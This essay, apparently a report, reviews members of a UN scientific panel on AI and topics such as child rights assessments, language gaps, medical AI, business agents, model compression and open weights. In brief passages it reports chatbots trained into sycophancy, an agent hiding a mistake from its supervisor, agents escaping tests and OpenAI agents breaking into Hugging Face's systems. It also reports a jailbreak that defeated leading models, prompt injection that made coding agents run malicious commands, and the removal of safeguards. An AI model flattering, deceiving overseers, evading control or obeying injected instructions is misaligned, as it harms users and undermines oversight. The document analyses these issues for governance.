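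A child rights impact assessment is meant to find such faults before children do. The assessor first establishes which children will use the product, including those who lie about their age, and then compares each feature with the rights in the Convention. The next step is to gather evidence, from children themselves as well as from experts, and to judge how likely, how serious and how reversible each harm would be. The company then changes the design and repeats the exercise after release, when it can see how children really use the product. For a companion chatbot, part of the assessment might look like this:

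| Feature | Right at stake | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in character when a child is in distress | Life, survival and development | Drop the role, state that it is software and direct the child to human help |
| Engages in sexual role play | Protection from sexual exploitation | Block it for children and test the block in long conversations |
| Agrees with the user to prolong the conversation | Health and development | Stop rewarding agreement and time spent |
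| Stores intimate disclosures | Privacy | Collect less, delete it sooner and keep it out of advertising |
| Shuts out everyone under 18 | Information and expression | Check whether a safer version would protect children as well |

The last row shows that the method goes beyond a safety checklist by also testing the remedy. The Panel argues for these assessments partly because many AI governance frameworks do not explicitly consider children. It compares them to human rights impact assessments, for which researchers developed a practical method after analysing more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities.

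But an assessment helps only if the company is willing to act on it. A firm that earns money from long conversations has a reason to judge the third row leniently, so an outsider would need to check its work. The Panel also warns that the real-world effects of the more than 40 types of AI governance instrument in use are rarely measured, and child rights assessments can have the same problem. Child safety is among the subjects the Panel plans to cover in a thematic brief.

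### Korhonen on language, and Pirker

Anna Korhonen directs the Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence at Cambridge. One of her fields is human-centric research, which starts from what people need and judges a system by how well it serves them. A system that scores well on a standard test may still serve them poorly.

The Panel draws some of its main findings about who gets left out from *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, a 2026 paper by Occhini, Korhonen and colleagues. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but the development and testing of AI models reflect only a small fraction of them. Over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations that AI systems would need to include them. Lack of data is therefore only part of the explanation, and targeted investment could help.

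This is a safety problem as well as a fairness problem. According to the United Nations Preliminary Report, models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence about a patient's treatment. A companion chatbot that passes its safety tests in English could still give unsafe answers to a child who speaks to it in another language.

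Johanna Pirker is a computer scientist who works on games and virtual environments. Her field is relevant to advanced AI because developers train agents in simulated worlds before the agents act in the real one. Neither the UN's list of members nor the Preliminary Report attributes a view on advanced AI to her personally.

The Panel found that AI's effect on human skills depends on how people use it. AI has helped pupils when teachers were well prepared and teaching goals shaped the tool, but it can undermine critical thinking when it replaces mental effort. About a third of teachers reported using AI in 2024, and only about 40% had received training in it. Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that he too struggles to resist handing tasks over to AI. He does not expect it to lighten anyone's workload, because email was also supposed to save time and then became a source of constant pressure.

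### Salvaggio's criticism of the Panel's definition

In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), published two weeks after the Preliminary Report, Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objected to the report's definition of AI and compared it with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems as pursuing "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the European Union restored the word "designed" in its AI Act a year later. The Panel's definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither a designer nor an objective.

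Salvaggio calls the result "the system from nowhere", a product that seems to have no makers. He points to the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". He says companies trained models on human feedback, which strengthened their tendency to flatter users, and executives released them because their business depends on engagement. He also notes that the Panel hardly mentions the workers who label training data.

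The Panel partly answers Salvaggio's criticism in its chapter on rights and democracy, which states that "the primary drivers of harm are design and deployment decisions". He quotes this line and calls it sensible, but thinks the rest of the document undermines it. He overstates this, since the Panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that teaching people about AI is no substitute for developers' responsibility. Still, the statement about design decisions appears in a passage on systems of influence, such as targeting and amplification. He is right that the definition should reflect it too, because a government that copied only the definition into a law would leave out developers' role.

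He is less convincing on deception. He writes that models did not learn to lie, and that developers prompted them with language that allowed lying as one path to a goal. That may describe some laboratory tests, but it doesn't fit the OpenAI incident well. A company can be fully responsible for behaviour that nobody there chose. Coeckelbergh had made a related point in 2022, writing that people who feel powerless against AI are really facing other people who use it.

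The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, wants the Panel to name the ownership and business model of big technology companies as its central finding. The Panel does report how concentrated the industry is, but judging who should own it would be hard to reconcile with a mandate that forbids prescribing policy. The definition is easier to fix. The next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

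### Present harm and future catastrophe

Salvaggio regards warnings of extinction as free advertising for the industry, because they draw attention to what a system can do and away from the people who built it. Coeckelbergh makes a similar complaint about Altman. The position of AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is between theirs and Bengio's. It takes long-term risks seriously but argues that outsized attention to superintelligence weakens governance when highly capable models already need rules.

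Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe and thinks the two concerns have the same root. In Health Tech World's *Chatbot-linked deaths highlight existential AI risks, says expert*, he discussed Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Raine's family has taken legal action against OpenAI. Soares argued that the chatbot's makers had not wanted or intended its behaviour, and that the same problem would be catastrophic in a much more capable system.

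The Panel's evidence gives him some support, since it classes sycophancy as both a failure of alignment and a danger to vulnerable users. Companies now largely design their own safety evaluations, so parents and security agencies both depend on developers' goodwill. Independent testing, incident reporting and clear liability would help both groups, and a legislator could support these measures without taking a view on superintelligence.

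But the overlap has limits. Even an AI perfectly aligned with a company's wishes could help that company profile voters or watch its users, so alignment would leave much of Coeckelbergh's concern unaddressed. And assessments of finished products, such as toys or chatbots, come too late to stop an agent from escaping during training. Governments would need additional rules for each problem, and the inspectors enforcing them would compete for the same budget.

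## Members who build AI products or apply AI in science

Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) and Román Orús (Multiverse Computing) work for companies that sell AI. Vipin Kumar, Martha Palmer, Lior Rokach and Melahat Bilge Demirköz work at universities. Most of their research is about making AI useful and finding where it fails, so it is a poor guide to how much any of them worries about losing control of AI. However, Rokach has co-written a blunt warning about the misuse of chatbots.

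### Barral and AI in health

Barral runs Google DeepMind's healthcare work from Paris. According to the World Health Summit's *Joëlle Barral*, she also oversees research into the theory and behaviour of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. She previously headed the surgical business at Verily, Google's sister company in life sciences.

Barral's public statements on health come from her job. In a July 2025 post on the company's blog, *Google France hosted a hackathon to tackle healthcare's biggest challenges*, she wrote that AI was already changing what is possible in medicine, from clinical trials to paperwork. The event gave 26 teams twelve hours to build prototypes on Google's open models. One of these models was MedGemma, part of a collection that Golden and Pilgrim (2025) present in *MedGemma* as lightweight starting points for developers of health software. Although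 a prototype built in a day shows that the models are easy to work with, it can't establish that they will benefit patients.

She also discussed healthcare on the podcast of her employer, Google DeepMind. The description of the episode, *AI and the Future of Health with Joelle Barral* (2025), lists wider access to care, more personal treatment and a return of "the joy of practicing medicine". It mentions no risks, though a promotional summary is weak evidence of her views on them.

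Screening for diabetic retinopathy, one of the podcast's subjects, is supported by much better evidence. Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels at the back of the eye, and treatment works best before the patient notices symptoms. A model examines a photograph of the retina for signs of damage, and the clinic refers patients who need treatment. The Panel states in the United Nations Preliminary Report that AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India and saved thousands from preventable blindness. Google Research reports more than one million screenings with its own model, some with a diagnosis in as little as two minutes.

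A fast diagnosis is of little use to someone who can't reach an eye doctor, and the Panel attributes the Indian result to combining AI with an existing care network that made sure patients received follow-up treatment.

The Panel's main scientific example, AlphaFold, also comes from Barral's company. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Determining that shape in a laboratory can take months. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, and over 3 million researchers use them. The Panel credits it with speeding up drug design, vaccine development and research on antibiotic resistance. However, the number of users shows only how widely the predictions are used, and a drug based on a predicted structure must still pass clinical trials.

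Both systems perform a single task, and the Panel finds such task-specific AI easier to govern where mistakes have serious consequences, because medical regulation already covers diagnostic tools. It considers general-purpose AI better suited to reducing paperwork and wants safeguards against its accidental use in clinical care. About one in four chatbot conversations already concerns health or wellness.

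Google is also working on more general medical systems. It is testing AMIE, a multi-agent research system, in clinical research settings. Google Research, not Barral, says AMIE can reason across a patient's history, laboratory results and scans. If AMIE works, it could find connections that a retinal screening tool would miss. It would also be harder to check. Examiners can test a screening model on thousands of photographs with known diagnoses, but a system that reasons across a whole medical record can go wrong in many more ways.

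### Savarese and reliable business agents

Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells companies software for tracking customers and sales, along with AI agents that do some of this work. Its research group aims to build what it calls "enterprise general intelligence", meaning AI that is both capable and consistent in business tasks.

Consistency matters because office work involves many steps. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, the figure rises to 82%. An agent that impresses people in a short demonstration can therefore still be too unreliable to handle refunds unsupervised.

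In 2025 Salesforce researchers, including Savarese, published CRMArena-Pro, a test that measures this problem. They filled a simulated company with invented customer records and gave agents 19 kinds of task in sales, customer service and pricing. The leading agents succeeded about 58% of the time when a single message contained the whole request, but only about 35% of the time when they had to ask for missing details over several turns. The agents also showed almost no awareness of confidentiality by default. Instructions to protect private data helped, but often made the agents worse at the task.

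Salesforce sells controls for agents, so it benefits when customers worry about uncontrolled ones. But the results also reflected badly on the kind of product it sells, so they are more believable than flattering ones would be. They are now old, because they describe agents from early 2025, and the Panel cites research finding that the length of software tasks leading agents can complete doubles every four to seven months.

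Better agents may still take time to raise productivity. The Panel compares AI with electricity, which reached factories decades before it brought clear gains, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. It also warns of "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about what AI can do, especially when companies blame layoffs on AI.

Reliability, in Savarese's sense, covers only part of the control problem. An agent that forgets a customer's discount is unreliable, but if it also hides the mistake from its supervisor, it is misaligned. Permissions and audit trails help with both problems, which is one reason Qinghua Lu's work on safeguards applies to ordinary sales departments as well as frontier laboratories.

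### Orús and compression

Orús is a physicist who co-founded Multiverse Computing in Spain. The company compresses large language models so they need less hardware. Its method, CompactifAI, uses tensor networks, a tool from quantum physics for describing many interacting particles without listing every possible combination of their states.

A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters. The method rearranges a table and splits it into smaller blocks joined by a limited number of links. It keeps the links that carry the strongest correlations and discards the rest, and a short round of retraining then repairs some of the damage. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Splitting it into two blocks with 100 links leaves about 820,000, about a twentieth of the original.

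In 2024 Orús and his colleagues at Multiverse published a test on Llama 7B, a Meta model with seven billion parameters. They combined their method with quantisation, which stores each number less precisely. The compressed model had 70% fewer parameters and took up 93% less memory, while its accuracy fell by 2 to 3%. At 32 bits per parameter, the original takes up about 28 gigabytes, so a 93% cut leaves about two gigabytes, which is small enough for a phone.

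The paper concludes that standard language models are much larger than they need to be, but its authors were writing about their own company's product, and Llama 7B was a small model even then. An average score can also hide uneven losses. A compressed model might score only slightly lower in English but far lower in a language that made up a tiny part of its training data. A health service that plans to use one should therefore test it again in the languages its patients speak.

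Lower hardware needs could save energy and help countries with few data centres. However, the Panel warns of rebound effects, in which savings from greater efficiency disappear because people use more of the cheaper product.

### What open weights give and take away

Compressing someone else's model requires access to its parameters, also called weights. The Panel compares four ways of releasing a model:

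| Type of release | What outsiders receive | Outsiders' control | Developer's ability to limit misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | Nothing substantial | None | The most, but still insufficient |
| Open-weight | The final weights | Medium | Almost none |
| Open-source | The weights and some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development | The whole development process | Maximum | Almost none |

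A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep patient records in the building, and the developer can't withdraw the model later. But the developer can't see how people use the model or intervene when someone misuses it, and further training can weaken or remove its safeguards. The Panel thinks this gap needs to be closed as open models approach dangerous capabilities.

Multiverse has shown that outsiders can substantially change a model they did not develop. In November 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that the company had made a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that was 55% smaller and, by the company's account, free of official Chinese censorship. Many users would welcome the removal of censorship, but someone with the same access could also remove a model's refusal to help with a cyberattack, and compression would let them run the result on cheaper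 machines.

### Rokach on attacks and safeguards

Rokach works on machine learning for security, a field that has long dealt with attackers who adapt. A malware detector is trained on examples of harmful and harmless programs. In 2018 Rokach and three colleagues showed how attackers could evade detectors that classify a program by the requests it makes to the operating system. They added useless requests to malware until the pattern looked harmless, and the malware still worked. A detector that scores well on past attacks may therefore still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

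Rokach and three co-authors were similarly sceptical of chatbots in *Dark LLMs* (2025). They warned about models that lack safeguards, either because their makers left them out or because users bypassed them with a jailbreak. A single jailbreak got several leading models to answer almost any harmful question, and its main idea had been online for more than seven months. The researchers alerted the companies and found many of their responses inadequate.

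They traced the weakness to training data, since a model trained on dangerous material can be led to reproduce it. They urged companies to screen that data, filter risky questions and answers, and develop ways to remove dangerous knowledge from trained models. This is the clearest statement on the risks of advanced AI from any of the four academics in this group. It concerns misuse by people and does not show what Rokach thinks of Bengio's warnings about agents with goals of their own.

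The paper is also relevant to Orús's work because Rokach and his co-authors expected the danger to grow as training became cheaper and open models spread. Their argument is strongest for models that can substantially help with an attack, which a small open model that sorts eye photographs cannot do, however widely people copy it.

The Panel has since documented that frontier models help both attackers and defenders. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. With the help of advanced models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from roughly 20 to 30 a month in 2025. AI systems are also targets. By hiding instructions in documents or code that coding agents read, attackers got widely used agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts.

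### Kumar, Palmer and Demirköz

Kumar is one of the founders of knowledge-guided machine learning, which builds what scientists already know into a model's training. He and his colleagues applied it to the temperature of lakes. An ordinary neural network learns from past measurements and can produce impossible results, such as dense water resting on top of lighter water. Their method adds a second term to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

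total loss = prediction error + λ × violations of physical law

The number λ sets how much weight the physics gets. The density of fresh water depends on its temperature and peaks at about 4°C, so a program can convert each predicted temperature into a density and penalise the model whenever density falls with depth. The check also works for days and depths with no temperature measurements.

The method can make a smaller model trained on less data more dependable. It works best where scientists have equations to build in, and there are none for honesty or for what a patient would want. Still, the Panel expects AI to move towards systems that combine statistical learning with explicit knowledge, a combination Kumar has worked on for years.

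Palmer studies how to represent the meaning of sentences so that a computer can use it. With Daniel Gildea and Paul Kingsbury, she created the Proposition Bank, a large collection of text in which people marked who did what to whom. In "Maria opened the door" and "The door opened", the door is the thing that opens, although it is the object of the first sentence and the subject of the second. The Proposition Bank gives it the same label in both.

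A large language model represents each word as a long list of numbers instead of using such labels. The numbers change with the surrounding text, and the model learns them by predicting what comes next. Researchers can use labelled sentences to check whether a model has identified the roles correctly. This matters more when a model can act, because an agent that confuses the sender of a payment with its recipient does more damage than a chatbot that makes the same mistake in an essay. Palmer published the Proposition Bank in 2005, so it doesn't show what she thinks of today's models.

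Demirköz directs METU IVMER, a research centre in Ankara that measures and simulates radiation in space and uses AI models to analyse it. Charged particles from the Sun and from beyond the solar system can damage a satellite's electronics, and a single particle can flip a stored 0 to a 1.

Severe solar storms are rare, which makes them hard to predict with machine learning. A model that predicted calm every day would be right nearly all the time but would miss every severe storm. Evaluators of AI agents have a similar problem with rare but disastrous failures. This similarity is in the data and isn't evidence of Demirköz's views on AI risk.

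### Do the benefits need ever more capable models?

In late November 2026, shortly before a summit on AI safety in Barbados, the Panel published its second thematic brief, on how countries can build AI capacity. The Panel found that countries can benefit without training frontier models. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) lists the options as using existing systems, running or adapting open ones, and building new ones. A country can adapt a language model at modest cost with rented computers and carefully chosen local data. Data is the most reusable part of the investment but currently receives the least money.

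The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* says that task-specific AI has already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. Countries can use test questions written with native speakers to check AI systems for the weaknesses in less common languages that the Panel reported in July.

As an example of local work, the United Nations Preliminary Report describes a healthcare assistant in one country's national health app. It was 93% accurate at deciding what care patients needed first, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. This result counts against the assumption that a country should simply buy the best-known system, though a single comparison can't establish that local systems are usually better.

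The strongest results in this section mostly support the brief. AlphaFold and retinal screening are specialised and don't need an agent that can browse the web or run code. Kumar's lake models are even narrower. A tool that returns a protein's shape may be wrong, but it has no means of escaping from a test.

However, a small model is not necessarily specialised. Orús's compressed models are still general, and if compression preserves their abilities, it preserves the dangerous ones too. MedGemma is specialised, but Google built it on a general model, so progress in general AI can improve specialised tools even for clinics that never use a frontier system.

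Careful design can also restrict a general model. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, a standard chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, and a version designed to give guided hints improved them by 127%. On a later test without AI, students who had used the standard chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI help. The guided version largely avoided this harm. Both versions used the same underlying model, so the difference came from the teaching design.

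The case for general capability is stronger for Savarese's agents, which must interpret unexpected customer requests and then act in several programs. The most capable models also seem to do best at finding old flaws in complex software. On a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, the success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year as general models improved. A country that used only narrow tools for work like this would give up real benefits, including some of its defences.

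According to Xinhua, the Panel also says that countries following the brief's approach can avoid many AI risks. That is true of risks from a country's own use of AI. But in 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, even though Hugging Face was not running them, and a health ministry whose most advanced AI is an eye-screening model could be attacked in the same way. Specialised tools can deliver much of what Barral and Kumar work towards without adding new agents that need controlling, but they can't protect their users if someone else loses control of an agent.
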